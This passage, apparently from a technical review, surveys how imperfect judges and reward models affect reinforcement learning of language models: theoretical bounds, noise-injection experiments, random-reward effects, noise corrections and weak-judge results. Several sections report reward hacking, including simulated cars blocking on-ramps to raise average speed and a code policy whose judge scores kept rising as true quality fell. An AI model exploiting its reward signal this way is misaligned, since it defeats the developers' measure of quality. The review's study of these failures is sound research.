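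In this analysis, if rating errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. How far to let the policy move from its starting point then depends on how much data the reward model was trained on.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as choosing among answers whose qualities are independent and normally distributed, using *M* comparisons between pairs of them. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* the permitted KL divergence and *p* the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

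gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't improve quality, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best. Ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more nats of useful movement. The bound holds for exact labels and for labels with random noise, but if a judge with a consistent bias supplies the labels, the reward model learns that bias more precisely as labels are added.

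The weakest assumption in all these results is that the judge's errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that real runs go wrong because errors depend on quality, and they give an example in which a little dependence is enough. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The judge makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within 1 point of the average, and scores all other answers exactly right. It is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. Yet a score of 8 almost certainly belongs to a near-average answer with a large positive error, because answers with a true quality of 8 are far rarer, so selecting harder for high scores keeps finding near-average answers.

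### A correlation that training breaks

The analysis so far has described errors on the starting policy's answers, but a judge's errors can change as the policy does. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition of reward hacking on this change. It has two parts:

- The proxy reward has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward over the behaviour of a starting policy.
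- A policy trained on the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the starting policy.

The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as one that gives high scores to bad answers. The second requires failure severe enough that the developer would have done better not to train at all. This is stricter than the common use of "reward hacking", which also covers runs where quality stalls while the score keeps rising.

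One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. Training on speed taught the cars to block the motorway on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps never moved. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. The same pattern appeared in simulations of a pandemic and of insulin dosing, and in a language model trained on a small reward model. In the language model experiment, a larger reward model was used as a stand-in for true quality, and without any penalty the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

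Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true improvement. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the starting policy,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one. Like Rényi divergence, it grows very fast when rare behaviour becomes common. If the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation, the bound guarantees some real improvement only while χ² is below 1.33 for a correlation of 0.5, or below about 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. Above these limits, quality may still have improved, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

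This result supports penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. For the language model, the best χ² penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty gave 16.81. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Both beat the starting policy's 16.37, and either penalty was far better than none. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same definition but trains the policy against the worst reward consistent with the measured correlation, which improved worst-case results in several environments.

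Measuring a judge only once, before training, therefore tests it on answers that training will replace. The test can also miss the judge's most important flaw. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that earns an undeserved top mark. A sample of 500 answers from the starting policy has a 95% chance of containing no example, and one example would barely change the correlation. Training can still make the trick common. A later test on the policy's current answers would then find it easily, if the developer has a trusted measure to compare with the judge.

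### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out which answers gain probability during training, and therefore which of a judge's errors training will amplify. It concludes that some errors do no harm and a few even help.

Their analysis makes three simplifications. There is only one prompt. The policy is a linear softmax model, which describes each answer by a fixed list of features, learns one weight per feature and converts the weighted totals into probabilities. And each update uses the exact gradient, so every possible answer contributes in proportion to its probability, whereas real training uses a small sample. In the simplest case, in which no two answers share features, the push on an answer is

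push = probability of the answer × its advantage

An answer therefore gains much from an update only if it scores above average and the model is already reasonably likely to produce it. Suppose the task is to summarise a report with three findings. The best summaries give all three, mediocre ones give only the first, and bad ones invent a finding.

| Type of error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
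| Harmful | A summary with an invented finding outscores a complete one | The policy learns to invent findings |
| Harmful | A common kind of summary with an invented finding gets a middling score, above average but below a complete one | The policy may stay with that kind for a long time |
| Benign | A summary with an invented finding gets 0.2 instead of 0, when the average is 0.5 | It still loses probability |
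| Benign | A bad summary in verse gets full marks, but the policy almost never writes verse | Little effect at first |
| Beneficial | A common kind of summary with only one finding gets a very low score | The policy may reach complete summaries sooner |

The categories depend on the policy as well as the judge. For example, giving bad verse full marks would be a serious error if the policy often wrote verse.

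### Errors on rare answers

A rare answer has little effect at first because its influence on the model is weighted by its probability. In practice, it may never be sampled. Shang and colleagues sampled roughly 78,000 answers per training run in their experiments, so a given one-in-a-million answer had only about an 8% chance of appearing in a run, if its probability stayed the same.

They prove a stronger result, which holds even when every possible answer contributes to the update. Compare training on the judge's scores with training on the true scores, when the two differ only on a set of rare answers. The two policies stay within a distance ε of each other up to time *T* if the starting probability of that set is at most

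2ε / (Δ × exp(10*B*²*T*))

where Δ is the judge's largest error on those answers and *B* is the length of the longest feature list, treated as a vector. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers.

Because of the exponential, this guarantee holds only briefly. With Δ = 1, *B* = 1 and a permitted distance of 0.01, the misjudged answers may have a combined probability of up to 2% at the start. That limit falls to about one in a million by *T* = 1, which is ten updates at the learning rate of 0.1 used in Shang and colleagues' small demonstrations, and to about one in 24 billion by *T* = 2. The proof has to allow for compounding, since the misjudged answers can become more common and, once the two policies differ slightly, their later updates differ too. A long run can therefore continue past the point where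 the guarantee holds, although the error doesn't necessarily become harmful then.

The formula for the push suggests that a bad answer usually spreads extremely slowly at first and then suddenly. Suppose the policy has otherwise settled on good answers, and a rare bad answer scores slightly higher. The bad answer's probability then grows at a rate proportional to its square, as in Rad and colleagues' equation for random errors. A flaw that begins in one answer in 1,000 therefore takes about ten times as long to become common as one that begins in one in 100. A judge's error can thus seem harmless for most of a run and become harmful near the end.

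### How under-rating mediocre answers can help

It is harder to believe that rating errors can help, but a small example from Shang and colleagues shows how. A policy can give five answers. The best has a true score of 1 and a probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a true score of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad ones each have a true score of −1 and share the remaining 45%.

With correct scores, the average is 0, so the best answer has an advantage of 1 and the mediocre one 0.8. Each answer's push is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best answer and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the mediocre one, eight times as large. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, the best answer becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest score. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time. The average score is then close to 0.8, so the best answer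 has an advantage of only about 0.2 and a tiny probability, and the policy almost stops improving.

Now suppose the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.9, and only the best answer is above it. The best answer gets a push of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and every other answer gets a negative push, so the policy moves straight to the best answer.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by lowering a mediocre answer's score can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that the mediocre answer starts out much more common than the best one and that the answers share no features. The second assumption is doubtful for language. A summary with one finding has much in common with a summary with three, so learning to write the first may help with the second. Shang and colleagues show that when the best and mediocre answers are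 similar in this way, a middling score for the mediocre one need not hold the policy back and may be necessary for reaching the best one. A developer would therefore need to know a good deal about the policy before deliberately lowering any scores.

They did find the effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO on prompts that each carried two formatting rules. A program checked compliance. One reward gave half a point for each rule obeyed, and the other gave a point only for obeying both. When one rule was much easier than the other, the policy could end up obeying only the easy one under the half-point reward, but could learn both under the all-or-nothing reward. The all-or-nothing reward worked in only about half of the runs, though. In the rest, the policy learned neither rule, presumably because it obeyed both too rarely to earn much reward. These results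 matter for rubrics because rubrics normally give partial credit.

### Accurate scores that are nearly equal

A judge can also slow training even when it ranks every pair of answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the policy's own answers to a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gives three answers 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 may have the order right, but the advantages are so small that the policy barely changes.

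They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast if it happens to give one good answer a much higher score than everything else.

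To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a large reward model standing in for true quality. They built one reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but squeezed the scores together, and put all the reward models on a common overall scale. The squeezed model had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary reward models. The ordinary models ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly, yet true quality rose faster with them. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of them raised true quality more than training on the true scores did. Across all the rewards tested, the gain in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. The negative correlation partly reflects the squeezed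 model, which they had designed to be accurate but to improve quality slowly.

The advantage of inaccurate models was temporary. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell.

GRPO should soften the problem, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which the algorithm in this experiment, RLOO, does not.

Even high initial variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. In the five-answer example, the correct scores have a variance of 0.82 and the scores with the beneficial error only 0.19, yet the policy learns faster from the scores with the error. Under the correct scores, the variance falls sharply once the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

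### Predicting which judge will work

Both analyses imply that no ranking of judges holds for every policy, because an error's effect and the spread of the scores depend on which answers the policy writes. Shang and colleagues used this to design a better test of reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as a mistake, but their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the mistake if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, since training would make that answer less common anyway.

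The researchers trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. They measured the gains with ArmoRM, a separate reward model used as a proxy for true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers, as the theory also suggests, didn't consistently help. Accuracy on a public benchmark, RewardBench2, predicted the gains much worse than accuracy on the training prompts.

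Four of the 13 reward models show how hard prediction is. The gains are comparable within a column but not between columns.

| Reward model | RewardBench2 score | Accuracy on training prompts | Gain, OLMo-2-1B | Gain, Llama-3.2-3B | Gain, Llama-3.2-1B | Gain, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 84.1 | 79.6% | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.18 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | not listed | 85.0% | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 2.26 |
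| InternLM2-1.8B | 39.0 | 82.8% | 0.28 | 0.22 | −1.95 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 77.8% | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 2.01 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, from Skywork, produced the second-smallest gain for two of the four policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest benchmark score and the lowest accuracy, produced the second-largest gain for the same two. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model was the best of the 13 for OLMo but produced very poor results for two other policies. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this. For Llama-3.2-1B, InternLM2 scored 85.0%, the same as a Skywork model that improved that policy by 0.39.

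## Experiments that corrupt a correct reward on purpose

A training run with one real judge can't separate the effect of the judge's error rate from the effect of the kind of errors it makes. Some researchers therefore start from a reward they trust, such as unit tests or an answer key, and flip a chosen share of its verdicts. They train a policy on the corrupted reward, then score the policy with the original one. Rad and colleagues' test on Python problems was one such experiment. Results from other experiments differ on how much noise a policy can tolerate, largely because the researchers corrupted the reward in different ways.

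### Inverting test results at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests that the program passed. An answer with no code block got −0.25 instead. They trained with GRPO, using groups of 16 answers and no KL penalty.

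In the main experiment, they inverted the test results for all 16 answers to a prompt with probability *p*, counting passes as failures and failures as passes. They made a new random choice each time a prompt came up. They left the −0.25 penalty unchanged. The table gives the average of two evaluations near the end of 260 training steps, always scored with the true test results. Before training, the policy scored 0.487.

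| Noise rate *p* | Runs | Late score | Difference from clean runs, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
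| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than a point, 30% by about two points, and 40% by more than eight. The intervals are wide enough that the loss at 20% could be nearly three points. They also cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so a different set of problems could give different losses. At 50%, the interval extends beyond the range of possible scores because some runs collapsed but not others.

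Noise at 40% mostly made the policy less reliable. Its best rate of solving a problem on the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but it still solved 89.4% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, the same as with clean rewards. In a smaller test on multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, with one run per condition, clean training raised the best score from 54.0% to 60.0%, and training with 30% noise raised it to 60.3%.

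### Why the policy can learn from inverted results

Inverting a group's results replaces each reward *r* with 1 − *r*. The group's mean *m* becomes 1 − *m*, so an answer that was *r* − *m* above the mean is now the same distance below it. The standard deviation doesn't change. Every advantage *A* therefore becomes −*A*, and the expected advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20% noise, eight out of ten visits to a problem push the policy the right way and two push it back, which leaves 60% of the push that noise-free rewards would give. The remaining push falls to 40% at 30% noise, 20% at 40% noise, and zero at 50% noise. The policy saw each problem about 33 times in 260 steps, so there were many visits over which the wrong pushes could cancel out.

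The scores fall much less than the push does. A policy that learns at 60% of the normal speed may still get close to its ceiling before the run ends. Adam, the usual optimiser, also rescales updates according to their recent size, so a smaller average push doesn't shrink the actual steps in proportion. The formula is exact only if every answer in the group contains a code block, because the penalty for omitting the block is never inverted. It also ignores clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the policy.

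Plesner and colleagues then compared four ways of spreading the same 10% noise. The table shows the best validation score for each, averaged over runs where there were several.

| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all 16 answers | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for all 16 answers | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
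| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Noise applied to all 16 programs in a group together did less damage than noise applied to each program separately. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the way GRPO calculates advantages suggests a reason. Suppose all 16 programs are correct. Inverting the whole group's rewards gives every program 0, so they tie and the policy learns nothing from them. If each reward instead has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, the chance that at least one correct program is marked wrong is 81%. If only one is, it gets an advantage of −3.87, which pushes the policy strongly away from a correct answer. Groups in which every program is correct become more common as the policy improves.

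A judge is unlikely to invert a whole group, though. When a problem is too hard for it, it would more plausibly accept or reject every answer, and either produces a tie. Plesner and colleagues approximated this with two independent random choices per group, one turning all passes into failures and the other turning all failures into passes. If only one of them happens, every answer gets the same reward. With probabilities of 50% and 5%, about half the groups tie, 47.5% stay intact and 2.5% are inverted. The best score in that run was 0.896, almost the same as with clean rewards. Losing half of the groups to ties apparently does much less harm than inverting a third of them.

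### Wrong answers that stay in the data

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, on problems whose official answers had been replaced with wrong ones. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had assembled these problems for *Spurious Rewards* by taking the model's most common answer to each problem and keeping the cases where that answer seemed to be wrong.

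Zhu and Kang sampled 20 of those answers and found that 8 were correct. The original check had rejected these 8 because the problem had several valid answers or because the answer was in a different format. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

After training on these, the policy scored lower than after training on correct answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition problems), 10.0 points on problems from the AIME competition and 8.5 points on problems from the AMC. It also did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box, right or wrong.

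Real human errors did similar damage. BIRD is a collection of questions paired with database queries that answer them. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of its training examples and corrected errors in 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

The main difference from Plesner and colleagues' experiment is that these errors never change. With 20% random noise, a problem that comes up 33 times is graded correctly about 26 times. A problem with a wrong answer in the key is graded against that same answer every time, so more training only reinforces it. J is negative on that problem because the reward accepts one wrong answer and rejects all the right ones.

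The noise percentages also mean different things. Inverting results at random half the time leaves no information about correctness on any problem, but if half the problems have wrong answer keys, the reward is still perfect on the other half. At low noise, the two studies' results are closer than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's policy lost about 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys, well within Plesner and colleagues' interval for 10% noise.

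A wrong label does the most harm when the policy is likely to give the same wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label affects training only if the policy can produce a matching answer, and therefore separates wrong labels the policy can match from those it can't. Zhu and Kang took their wrong labels from the policy's own answers, and the policy's average reward was 149% higher with these labels than with the correct ones.

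Keys filled with random numbers left the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level, although by this reasoning they should do little because the policy would rarely match them. Accidental matches may be the cause, since a wrong answer that is the only one in a group of 16 to match the key gets an advantage of +3.87.

A weak judge's mistakes probably resemble a fixed wrong answer key more than errors drawn at random each time, because a frozen judge that compares answers with its own solution will tend to repeat its mistake whenever the problem comes up. In arithmetic experiments, *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* found that consistently rejecting certain right answers had much the same effect as random noise, but consistently accepting certain wrong answers did not.

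### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues' own results are harder to explain. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

| An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | +29.1 |
| it matches the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| it matches an answer labelled as wrong | +24.1 |
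| a coin comes up heads | +21.4 |
| it contains an answer in a box | +13.8 |

Zhu and Kang argue that mislabelled data invalidates the result for wrong answers, and their cleaned data produced a much larger gap. Their objection doesn't apply to the coin-flip rewards, which use no labels. Flipping a coin for each answer also differs from putting a random number in the answer key, which rewards the same answer every time.

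Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on any of the flawed rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. Llama and OLMo models, which don't have this useful habit, mostly gained nothing from the flawed rewards or got worse.

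Coin-flip rewards can strengthen a habit even though their expected advantage is zero. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by about 20% within a batch, GRPO typically stops pushing it further in that direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20% without exceeding 1, so clipping blocks some of the downward pushes but none of the upward ones. Random pushes therefore add up to a slight rise for tokens that were already likely. When the researchers removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

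Other papers dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's choices are and supplies no useful signal. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination, because the model had already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, and identifies the layers involved.

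Some of Shao and colleagues' figures fit the contamination account. On the 2024 AIME problems, rewards based on coin flips and wrong labels each raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct answers. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the model's training data, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Contamination and clipping could both contribute, since the model was already likely to recall answers it had seen.

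### Why a weak judge needs a control

Random rewards, assigned by coin flip, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, so a 20-point gain from a weak judge's ratings would not be strong evidence that the ratings helped. To show that they did, a researcher has to train the same policy on random rewards and on a reward for format alone, then show that the judge's ratings produced a larger gain than either. Testing a second model family also helps, because the gains from random and format rewards vary so much between families.

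The starting score needs checking too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without it. When the starting score is low, part of the gain may come from the model learning to present its answers properly.

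The judge with J = 0 was a suitable control in Rad and colleagues' experiment. The policy gained only 0.6 points with that judge, so the larger gains with better judges seem to come from their verdicts.

Plesner and colleagues had no format-only run, but two of their settings approximate one. With 50% noise, the test results carry no information on average, while the penalty for a missing code block remains. The best score in these settings averaged 0.599 when one random choice inverted the group and 0.781 when they used two separate choices, both well above the starting score of 0.487. Early in training, many answers ran out of space before they reached any code, so learning to finish could account for much of the improvement.

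### Correcting the reward with known error rates

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, it seems possible to undo the errors on average. The usual formula replaces a reward *r* of 0 or 1 with

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects, so the denominator is J. In the earlier example, the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so the corrected reward is (1 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1.5 for an acceptance and (0 − 0.4)/0.4 = −1 for a rejection. A right answer then receives 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 1 = 0, as they would under a perfect judge.

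Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested this correction and a second one, which reweights the updates and needs only the false-negative rate. Both gave better results on maths than uncorrected training, and models trained with the second learned faster and tolerated heavy noise better. They estimated the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based program had rejected, such as 12/36 when the answer key had 1/3.

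The formula adds no information, since it only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO cancels out both changes. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* and propose a further step for GRPO, dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect judge would produce. They also tested the simple formula with Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

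The error rates of two reward models were estimated from about 1,500 school maths examples. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points across four combinations of policy and reward model. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

These gains may have little to do with removing noise. If every prompt has the same error rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This has the same effect as giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which a developer could do without measuring any errors. In one test with artificial noise, a Llama model scored 71.0% with corrected rewards and 65.7% with perfect ones, which suggests the original settings were poor.

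The GRPO results raise a different doubt, about whether the full correction's gain is more than chance. The simple formula should make no difference with GRPO, yet one policy reached 76.5% without it and 72.8% with it. This 3.7-point gap presumably reflects chance differences between runs, and it is larger than the 2.7 points the full correction gained in the same comparison.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the formula to a model that operates a computer by clicking and typing. The judge, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, saw only the instruction and the final screenshot and decided whether the task was complete. The researchers set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to measure the judge's error rates, then trained with an algorithm called PPO. These are the success rates when they trained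 a separate policy for each operating system:

| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

On Linux, raw verdicts raised the success rate by 13.5 points even though the judge was poor. Its error figures imply that it accepted about 48% of successful attempts and 25% of failed ones, so J was only about 0.23. However, Sumyk and Kosovan did not include a random-reward control or report margins of error. The correction added an average of 5.1 points with separate policies, but only about 1.6 when one policy learned all three systems.

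All these corrections assume that error rates stay the same. El Mansouri and colleagues measured theirs partly on correct solutions in which they had changed some numbers, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than those changes. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the judge's error rates may shift as the policy improves and reaches new kinds of screens. If the example judge came to accept 80% of wrong answers instead of 40%, the old formula would give both right and wrong answers an average reward of 1.

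Error rates that differ between problems cause similar trouble. Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' second correction with wrong answer keys for half the problems. They supplied the true noise rate, but the correction didn't consistently outperform ordinary GRPO. A correction based on the average error rate can't fix a problem whose key is wrong, because the right answer still earns less reward than the wrong answer in the key.

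### Errors that a policy can seek out

Injected noise usually gives a policy nothing to exploit. If each result flips with probability *p*, a program with a real score of *r* gets an expected score of *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*r*. Below 50% noise, the policy can raise its expected score only by raising its real score. A fixed error in an answer key rewards a wrong answer, but only one answer to one problem. A real judge may have a weakness that the policy can exploit on every problem, such as accepting wrong solutions that contain a reassuring phrase. Random flips can't reproduce this kind of weakness, but researchers can deliberately plant one in a judge.

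In their last experiment, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a real judge, a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached a best score of 0.871 on the real tests, close to the 0.900 from training on those tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704. That is above the starting score of 0.487 but between the two scores reached with uninformative test results, so it isn't clear that the small judge's verdicts helped.

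The small judge's overall accuracy doesn't explain the poor result. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its acceptances that were correct with the share of real passes it accepted, was about 0.72 to 0.85. Flipping 30% of results at random would give a similar F1 score, 0.75 to 0.81, if 65% to 90% of the tests really passed. Policies trained with that much random noise reached 0.880.

The real score of the policy trained with the small judge, measured on validation problems, peaked within the first 40 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores for its programs on training problems kept rising. Plesner and colleagues consider this consistent with the policy exploiting the judge's errors, but they ran each judge only once and didn't identify a specific exploit. The difference between the two sets of problems could also explain part of the gap.

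## Experiments in which small judges trained better models

Plesner and colleagues could choose the errors in their corrupted test results but not the errors their 4-billion-parameter judge made, and it remained unclear whether that judge helped. Other researchers have trained policies with small judges and report clearer gains. How much we can learn about weak judges from these gains depends on whether the judge was really weaker than the policy, how it acquired its skill at judging, and who graded the trained policy.

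### Early results, 2023–2024

Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small, from a family of models that Google released in 2023. For the summary task, they first fine-tuned it on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it by reinforcement learning on a judge's ratings. Human raters ranked its summaries against those it wrote before reinforcement learning. The trained models wrote longer summaries, which raters tend to prefer, so the researchers also estimated the win rate for summaries of equal length.

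| Task | Judge | Use of the ratings | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | PaLM 2 Large | Train a reward model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | Train a reward model | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | Score answers directly | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful dialogue | PaLM 2 Large | Train a reward model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | Score answers directly | 66% | not given |

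A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Replacing the large judge with one the same size as the policy lowered the win rate on summaries by three percentage points. This difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared after correcting for length. When raters compared outputs from the two policies trained with small judges, they preferred those from the policy trained by direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length.

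The small judge agreed with human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it picked the same position both times in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. They therefore had it rate every pair in both orders and averaged the results. For example, if it gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A is second and 0.2 when A is first, it favours the second summary both times, but the average for A is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, which still shows a slight preference for A.

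A reward model trained on these labels agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out pairs. This figure is only loosely comparable with the 62.7%, which comes from a different set of pairs. But a reward model should agree with people more often than its training labels do if some of the judge's errors are random and cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs.

In the dialogue test with direct scoring, the judge was the same model that training started from, so no stronger model supplied the reward. However, an off-the-shelf language model helped choose which version of each policy to evaluate.

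Also in 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which strong pretrained models learned from labels produced by weaker ones. The strong models usually outperformed the weaker ones, but the results were worse for reward modelling, the task closest to a judge's, than for other tasks. The experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the strong models learned to give labels rather than to write answers for a judge to rate.

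*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) extended the idea to models that write text. The judge was OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, and the policies had between 1.3 and 13 billion. Tao and Li used about 100,000 pairs of assistant replies, with a human label for the better reply in each pair. They trained the judge on part of the data, used it to label the rest, and trained the policies on its labels.

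The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each more probable relative to the other. It needs no reward model. Because the policy generates no new answers during training, it cannot find ones that the judge overrates, as it can in reinforcement learning.

A large reward model scored the resulting policies in place of human raters. Policies trained on the small model's labels matched or beat policies trained on human labels for the same pairs. The same was true for three 7-billion-parameter models from other families, and for summarization. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts, each won about half the time. Using a larger judge made little difference, as labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B produced similar results. Labels from OPT-125M sometimes produced better results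 than GPT-4's, but GPT-4 was only prompted, while the smaller judges had been trained on human choices from the same dataset.

OPT-125M agreed with the human label on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li ran another test that helps explain how such an inaccurate judge could do as well as people. They trained a policy only on pairs where OPT-125M's label differed from the human one. The policy's score from the large reward model still rose from about 2.2 to 4.0, compared with 4.8 after training on all the pairs. Tao and Li attribute this partly to unreliable human labels, since the large reward model's choice matched OPT-125M's in 44% of these disagreements.

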